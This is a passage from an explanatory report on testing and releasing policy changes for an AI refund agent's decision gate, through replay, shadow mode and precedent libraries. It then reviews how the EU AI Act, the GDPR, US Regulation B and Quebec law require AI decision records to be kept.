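Refused actions also have no observed outcome. The retailer never paid the 40 refunds, so it can't learn from its records how many would have proved fraudulent. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* describes the same problem in bank disputes, where automated decisions affect which transactions go through and which outcomes anyone later sees. If version 8 allows some of the refunds that version 7 refused, the retailer will learn what they cost only after it starts paying them.

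Finally, agents may behave differently under a new rule. An agent that learns that the gate is reading a flag again may wait, resubmit the refund or offer store credit, and May's records contain none of these reactions. Rerunning the agent doesn't easily solve this. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) discusses the "replay divergence problem", in which the same log can lead to different results after a change of model or prompt. Replay is therefore much more reliable for a gate with fixed rules than for the agent whose proposals it checks.

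### Replay in systems from 2026

Companies already sell replay tools for conventional policy engines. Solozobov describes a product from Styra that applies modified policies to old OPA decision logs, and one from Permit.io that repeats past permission checks. Either approach would suit the refund gate, but neither covers a decision that also depends on a model, its prompt and the tools available to it.

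*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes open-source software for recording and rerunning whole agent sessions. In its "mocked" replay, the agent's program runs again but receives the recorded replies from the model and supported tools. If the program makes a call with no recorded reply, the replay stops with an error by default. This is sensible because a program that contacted the live systems would mix old evidence with new and might pay a refund twice.

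A separate command compares two sessions. It returns one error code if they differ and another if it can't compare them, for example because a file is unreadable, so an operator won't mistake missing evidence for a changed result. The retailer needs to make the same distinction for its five undated refusals.

NovaFabric also has an experimental mode for exploring what would have happened under different conditions. If an operator substitutes another model reply, the rerun program receives it, but a substituted tool result changes only the output file. This mode therefore can't show how an agent that receives the gate's rulings as tool results would react to version 8. The software has an extensive set of automated tests, but the report on it presents no new experiments. Replay has changed in several ways since an earlier evaluation, and nobody has yet evaluated those changes in the same way.

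*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar replay for testing a new model. The operator gives the new model the old tool results from, for example, 50 stored investigations and checks whether it reaches the same verdicts. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) scores whether a record contains what a replay would need, but does not run the replay.

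*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements, but of a different kind of replay. Its controller withdraws an approval if the facts, policy or authority behind it change before the action happens. In one example, an insurance agent that can approve claims below $5,000 approves one for $4,800. A new estimate then raises the loss to $7,200, so the controller holds the payment for a senior reviewer.

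The researchers wrote 42 cases as lists of events and ran them through this controller and a simpler one that never rechecks an approval. The cases included 23 actions that should not have gone ahead, given the final facts.

| Result | No recheck | With rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted actions that took effect | 15 of 23 | 1 of 23 |
| Proposed actions sent to a person | 5 of 43 | 14 of 43 |

The one remaining action was valid when the controller released it, but the facts changed before it was complete. The extra safety came with nearly three times as many referrals. Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote both the rules and the cases, that the simpler controller could not have caught these changes, and that a gate that rechecks the policy just before acting could catch many of them. They used no live agent. The test shows that the controller follows its specification, but not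 how much harm it would prevent in a real business.

They also show how to reconstruct an old ruling from the stored inputs, policy version and log position. Three runs of each case gave identical records. A reviewer needs to re-derive the ruling under the old policy to understand a past decision, but doing so doesn't test a new policy.

The evidence for VeriWeave has a similar limit, because Mohsenzadegan and colleagues didn't measure whether operators who see a decision diff write better policies. They tested VeriWeave on 60,000 synthetic cases, some of which involved a policy change. When they removed the replay component, which ties each request to the policy version for its date, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 91.6%, and the gate wrongly allowed 6.7% of all cases instead of none. This supports keeping old policy versions and applying the one that matches each request's date.

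### Approving and releasing version 8

The person who drafts version 8 shouldn't be the only one to approve it. NovaFabric requires a proposer and a separate approver for some changes, and checks their signatures against a list that the operator controls. In an earlier release, one of these checks created a key for any name it hadn't seen before, so one person could fill both roles by entering a second name. The retailer should test its own approval system for the same flaw.

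The approver should see the text of the change, the decision diff and the 15 cases that replay couldn't settle. This is easier if the rules are separate from the payment software. Peng and Wu designed their gate this way, so most policy changes don't require changes to the payment code.

Before version 8 takes effect, the retailer can run it in what engineers call shadow mode. The gate evaluates both versions but acts only on version 7. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) recommends starting new policies like this, partly because rules that seem reasonable alone can block too much together. It considers rules that each estimate a probability πⱼ of a violation, and combines them as:

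v = 1 − Πⱼ(1 − πⱼ)

If two rules each give a probability of 0.3, the combined value is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51. A system that intervenes above 0.5 would allow the action under either rule alone but stop it when the two are combined.

Shadow mode also supplies what was missing for the 10 old readings. Reading a flag is harmless, so the gate can read it again during the trial and record what version 8 would have decided. Shadow mode still can't show what happens after a refund that only version 8 would allow. To find out, the retailer can apply version 8 to a small share of refunds first, and should decide beforehand what result would make it stop.

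The release needs a clear starting point. Suppose version 7 covers refunds decided before 1 June, and version 8 covers refunds proposed from 1 June. A refund that an agent proposes on 31 May and the gate decides on 1 June falls under neither. In the tests by Bhadane and colleagues, uncertainty about which rule version applied was the main problem in three of the 15 cases where an approval later became invalid. The retailer can avoid the gap by applying the version in force when the gate decides. If the policy changes between the decision and the payment, the gate should check the refund again.

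### Reopening earlier decisions

The retailer can use version 8 to find doubtful decisions from May, but it should still judge them by version 7. Rule F already allowed a refusal only if the flag was open. If the fraud team's history shows that a flag was closed at the time of the ruling, that refusal was wrong under the policy then in force, and the desk should reopen it even if the customer never complained. If the flag was open, the refusal stands despite the old reading.

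The desk should also check today's flag before paying anyone, since the fraud team may have opened a new investigation. That would be a reason to withhold payment now, but it wouldn't make the refusal in May correct.

The copying job's log may show when the gate received its copy for the five undated refusals. If no surviving log does, these cases cannot be decided under the 24-hour test. The fraud team's history may still show that a flag was closed, which would be enough to reopen the case. Otherwise, the desk can offer the customer a new review without claiming that the first decision was right or wrong.

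Reopening every decision since the policy changed would waste a lot of work. Bhadane and colleagues compared rechecking approvals after any change to the case with rechecking them only after a change to something the approval relied on. In five cases full of irrelevant events, the first method caused 74 rechecks and the second caused none. Both found all 15 outdated approvals in the main set. The second method needs a complete list of what each decision relied on, and the researchers had written those lists themselves. If the retailer's records omit an input, its search can miss a decision it should reopen.

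### Which settled cases may serve as precedent

Some lessons from a challenge do not belong in a rule. Reviewers may also look at how colleagues settled similar cases, and AI agents can search old rulings before proposing a new one. A mistake in one ruling can then spread to many others. Akhtar and Freeman give the example of staff copying a temperature sensor's wrong label to every other unit of the same model.

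They propose a gate that decides which settled cases may serve as precedent. It works in three steps:

1. Only a decision that a reviewer has verified can enter the library of precedents.
2. The system records each admission and who was responsible for it.
3. A reviewer can later remove a precedent, and the system then flags the decisions that relied on it for review.

For the refund desk, verification should require more than a closed complaint. If the retailer pays a customer as a gesture of goodwill, the payment doesn't establish that the refusal was wrong. The R-204 review is a better candidate for precedent because it compares the gate's copy with the fraud team's history. The desk should use it only for the point it settled, which is that a refusal under rule F does not stand if the flag was already closed. The review does not support paying €1,800 without a manager's approval.

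A policy change can also make a precedent obsolete. If a reviewer ruled under version 7 that a three-day-old reading was recent enough, the desk should remove that ruling from the library when version 8 takes effect. The ruling remains a valid record of the reviewer's decision.

Akhtar and Freeman have designed this gate but not built it. Their working software starts with a ready-made set of precedents and doesn't add new decisions to it. They leave open how far a bad precedent would spread before anyone removed it, and whether precedents make later decisions more accurate. An operator trying this should record from the start which precedents each ruling relied on, because otherwise nobody could find the rulings to review when a precedent turned out to be bad.

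## What laws and standards require of AI records

The retailer in R-204 keeps detailed records because they help it find and correct mistakes. The EU's AI Act makes record-keeping compulsory for some AI systems. Other laws give people a right to reasons or a review, which an organisation can hardly honour without records.

The AI Act divides its duties between the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. An operator is usually a deployer, but a bank that builds its own credit model is both provider and deployer.

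### High-risk systems and the postponed dates

Most of the duties apply only to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first group is systems with sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives credit scoring, exam scoring and software that sorts job applications as examples. The second group is AI systems that are safety components of products regulated under the safety laws listed in Annex I, for example in robot-assisted surgery.

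The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) therefore moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

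Systems already in use may be exempt for longer. If a bank installs a credit model in November 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only after a significant change to its design. The exemption also covers new copies of the same model. Most banks update their models, but the regulation doesn't define how large a change counts as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

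A shop's refund agent is on neither list. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Act imposes no duties on minimal-risk systems, and a chatbot only has to make clear that it is a chatbot. The Commission estimated when drafting its proposal that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. The customer in R-204 would have to rely on other laws.

### Logging and retention

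Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* page gives three purposes for the logs: to identify risks and substantial modifications, to help the provider monitor the system after sale, and to help the deployer monitor its operation.

Only remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, has a list of what the log must contain. The log must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Someone wrongly identified could ask to see the image and find out who confirmed the match. The list does not include the system's confidence in the match or the threshold it used.

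Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Each has to keep only the logs under its control. If a supplier runs the model on its own computers, the deployer may hold very few logs, so it should secure access to them in its contract. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires.

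For some systems, the European Commission's AI Office can order a company to retain all the data and documents the Office considers necessary for an investigation. Its powers cover most systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI systems within very large online platforms. Such an order serves the same purpose as the hold on R-204, but it can't recover logs the company has already deleted.

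### Oversight, incidents and explanations

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Zhao and colleagues note that these overseers must be able to understand a system's limits and stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much. Article 14 doesn't require a record of what an overseer saw or why she agreed with the system. For remote biometric identification, at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, so their names belong in the log.

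A deployer will still need evidence that the oversight took place. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* lists a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority to decide, the event that triggers a review, the route for escalating a case, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. It does not count an organisational chart as evidence.

Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a likely link between the system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer that discovers an incident must tell the provider and the authorities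 immediately. Until the provider has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in ways that could affect a later investigation of the cause. An operator that repairs its gate and overwrites the faulty version could therefore lose evidence that it was supposed to preserve.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a right to contest. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to RGPD's *Article 86* page, that person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that a human made with an AI system's help. It excludes critical infrastructure systems and applies only where no other EU law already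 provides the same right.

BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The article itself grants a right to an explanation but not to a review, and it doesn't require the deployer to show the applicant any records.

The start date of Articles 73 and 86 is unclear in practice. The 2026 regulation did not postpone them, so both formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. But they concern high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems apply only from December 2027, so few people can count on an Article 86 explanation before then.

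### The GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The GDPR already gives people rights over some automated decisions, including decisions by systems that the AI Act does not regulate. Article 22 generally forbids decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, express her view and contest the decision.

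Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this meant an explanation of the individual result. Advocate General Pikamäe, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, concluded in an opinion that the right covers both the method and the reasons for a particular result, according to AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society.

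The Court settled much of the question in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data it used and how.

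The Court also said that a complex formula would not be enough of an explanation, and neither would a detailed description of every step. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed. If the agency believes that the information contains trade secrets, it may not simply refuse to explain, but must give the secrets to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much she may see.

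Because of the word "actually", an agency that has since replaced its model cannot explain an old score by describing the new model. It needs to have kept the old version and the inputs, even though the GDPR doesn't explicitly require a decision log. Freiesleben and colleagues object that an explanation may not show whether a decision was wrong, and the ruling doesn't resolve that objection. But a customer who learns which data the agency used can at least check the data.

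For R-204, the customer can ask the retailer for her personal data, including the fraud flag. The retailer normally has one month to reply. If she asked on 13 May, the answer would be due by 13 June, eight days before rule T barred her refund. If the request was complex, the retailer could extend the deadline by two months, and she would learn about the flag too late. Whether she could use Article 22 is less certain, because the retailer could argue that a delayed refund of €1,800 does not affect her significantly enough.

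### Credit in the United States and automated decisions in Quebec

US credit law required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit long before current AI systems existed. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses credit, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. Saying that she failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. A bank that refused someone because her score was 0.58 and the threshold was 0.60 would have to identify what lowered the score.

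The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. For consumer credit, the lender must generally keep the application, the information it used and the stated reasons for 25 months, more than four times the AI Act's minimum for logs.

Quebec's private-sector privacy law covers any decision about a person that a business bases exclusively on automated processing of personal information. The effects need not be significant, so a refund refusal could qualify. The business must tell the person that the decision was automated. If she asks, it must also disclose the personal information it used and the reasons, principal factors and parameters behind the decision. She can have the information corrected and present her case to an employee who can review the decision.

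The Quebec law also requires a business to ensure that personal information is accurate and up to date when it uses the information for a decision, and to keep that information for at least a year afterwards. If R-204 had happened in Montreal, the three-day-old flag would have been a legal problem as well as a technical one, and the retailer would have had to keep the evidence of it.

### Who must record what, and by when

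The table below combines these duties. The laws seldom list fields, so the third column gives what an organisation would need in order to show that it complied.

| Duty | Responsible | Fields needed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic logging (AI Act, Article 12) | Provider | Time, system version, inputs, outputs, errors, changes to the system | From 2 December 2027 for Annex III; from 2 August 2028 for Annex I |
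| Keeping logs (Articles 19 and 26(6)) | Provider and deployer, each for the logs it controls | Creation date, deletion date, any hold | At least six months; same start dates |
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Provider designs it; deployer assigns staff | Reviewer, authority, what the reviewer saw, action, reason | Same start dates |
| Incident reports (Article 73) | Provider; deployer alerts the provider and authorities | Time of discovery, version, harm, likely cause, correction | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; two for the most disruptive incidents |
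| Explanation of a decision (Article 86) | Deployer | The system's output and its role, main facts, rule or threshold, final decision | On request; the article sets no number of days |
| Access and review (GDPR, Articles 15 and 22) | Organisation that controls the data | Personal data used, method and version, result, human review | Usually one month for an access request |
| Reasons for refusing credit (US Regulation B) | Lender | Application, information used, principal reasons | Usually 30 days to notify; keep for 25 months |
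| Reasons for an automated decision (Quebec) | Business | Personal information used, reasons, main factors, the person's comments | Reasons on request; keep the information for at least one year |

An operator subject to several of these laws can use one log for all of them. A record of each decision's inputs, versions, rule, result and reviewer would cover most of the requirements in the third column, and the operator could set the deletion date by the longest retention period that applies.

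### A compliant log that can't settle a challenge

None of Article 12's three purposes is to let someone contest a decision. Suppose a bank's credit model produces these entries after the rules take effect:

```
2027-12-06 09:30  model 4.2  run completed, no error
2027-12-06 18:00  model 4.2  approval rate 61%, within range
2027-12-07 11:02  model 4.2  paused by analyst, resumed 11:10
```

The entries help the provider notice faults and the bank monitor the model. An applicant the model refused at 09:30 can't use them to find out what income the bank had on file, what score she received or which threshold applied. If her file contained somebody else's debt, the model would still have run without an error.

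A regulator might find this log inadequate even under Article 12. The Act counts threats to fundamental rights as risks, and a pattern of wrongful refusals could be one. Such a pattern would be hard to detect without the inputs and outputs. But the article could also be read to require the bank to log only unusual events and overall statistics. As Zhao and colleagues point out, Article 12 requires logs without specifying which records would settle a particular claim.

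The bank must also give the applicant an explanation under Article 86, and may have to assemble it from the loan file, the model's log and what its staff remember. If she asks after seven months, the bank may have already lawfully deleted the log.

### The Spanish guide to records

Official guidance can recommend more than the Act requires. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), developed a non-binding guide to records through a pilot scheme with companies and published it before the new dates were set. AESIA advises organisations to start with the reason for keeping a record, then set its objectives and scope, choose the fields, and name the people responsible.

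The guide lists 19 kinds of information that a record may contain, including:

- the time of each action and who performed it
- the model, its version and its settings
- the input data and their source
- the outputs, with any alerts
- links to other records

One of AESIA's examples is a system that assesses employees for promotion. Its record contains much more than the bank's three log entries. It includes the candidate's education, experience and skills, the scores and assessors' comments, and the final decision with its justification. An employee who was denied promotion could check whether the record listed her qualifications correctly and whether the justification matched her scores.

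The list has gaps when applied to R-204. It includes the source of an input but not when the system last read it, and it has no specific entry for the policy version or for a way to challenge the result. A general entry for any other evidence the record needs could cover all three, but only if the record's designer thought of them.

AESIA also wants someone to authorise and document every deletion, and forbids destroying records involved in legal proceedings. In the promotion example, it suggests that someone independent of the system's development and administration could be in charge of capturing the records, which would make it harder for a developer to leave out an embarrassing event.

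### Two standards still on the way

Harmonised standards could eventually provide more detail. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the part of the AI Act that the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that only a standard on quality management had appeared. The others, including the one on logging, were still in development.

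The draft European standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. *EU AI Act* (2025), by the German technology association VDE, lists the draft's topics: implementing logging, using risk management to choose which events to log, what providers and deployers need for monitoring, the content of the instructions, and special rules for remote biometric identification. VDE does not reproduce the requirements, so it is unclear from its summary whether the draft would require providers to log the inputs to each decision.

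The European draft refers to ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging events in AI systems. Countries voted on a draft of the international standard between November 2025 and February 2026. The public preview of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025) contains only the cover pages. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, now gives the international text a 2026 number and lists the European version as a final draft. As of December 2026, neither document therefore provides the legal benefit of a harmonised standard.

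According to VDE's summary of the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, three situations trigger logging: normal operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. The logs mostly record errors and how the system handled them, such as error codes, severity, retries and recovery, along with times and the identities of components and users. An annex offers a sample data structure that organisations can adapt.

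A log designed around errors would help little in R-204. It might show that the job copying the fraud flag had failed, but the gate itself produced no error. The draft that VDE summarised imposes no fixed schema, so an operator can add inputs and rules to its log. The final text may differ from that draft.

### Leaving the format open

Lawmakers have good reasons not to prescribe a single format. An insulin pump's record needs to include blood glucose levels before and after each dose, while a promotion system's record needs to include qualifications and assessors' comments. A format that suited both would be very long or very vague. A format written into law would also be slow to change, and records for AI agents already need fields, such as chains of delegation, that records for credit models don't.

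The European Union reasoned similarly in 2026 when it dropped a proposed binding template for providers' monitoring plans. It wanted providers to fit the plans to their own organisations, and asked the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027. Compulsory fields also don't guarantee useful answers. For example, one platform typed "empty" into its statement of reasons under the Digital Services Act.

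Records from different companies are harder to compare when each company can choose its own format. Under the amended Act, bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain machine-readable documentation through the market surveillance authorities. But field names can still differ between banks, so an equality body investigating refusals at ten of them might have to write ten sets of queries. The IETF's drafts could help with the technical part, but no bank has to adopt them.

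Lawmakers could leave the format open but set stricter requirements for what the record must make possible. They could add a fourth purpose to Article 12, which would be to let an affected person, or someone acting for them, check and challenge the inputs, version and rule behind a decision. Makers of insulin pumps and credit models would choose different fields, but a regulator could test both kinds of record by picking a past decision and asking someone to re-derive it from the record.
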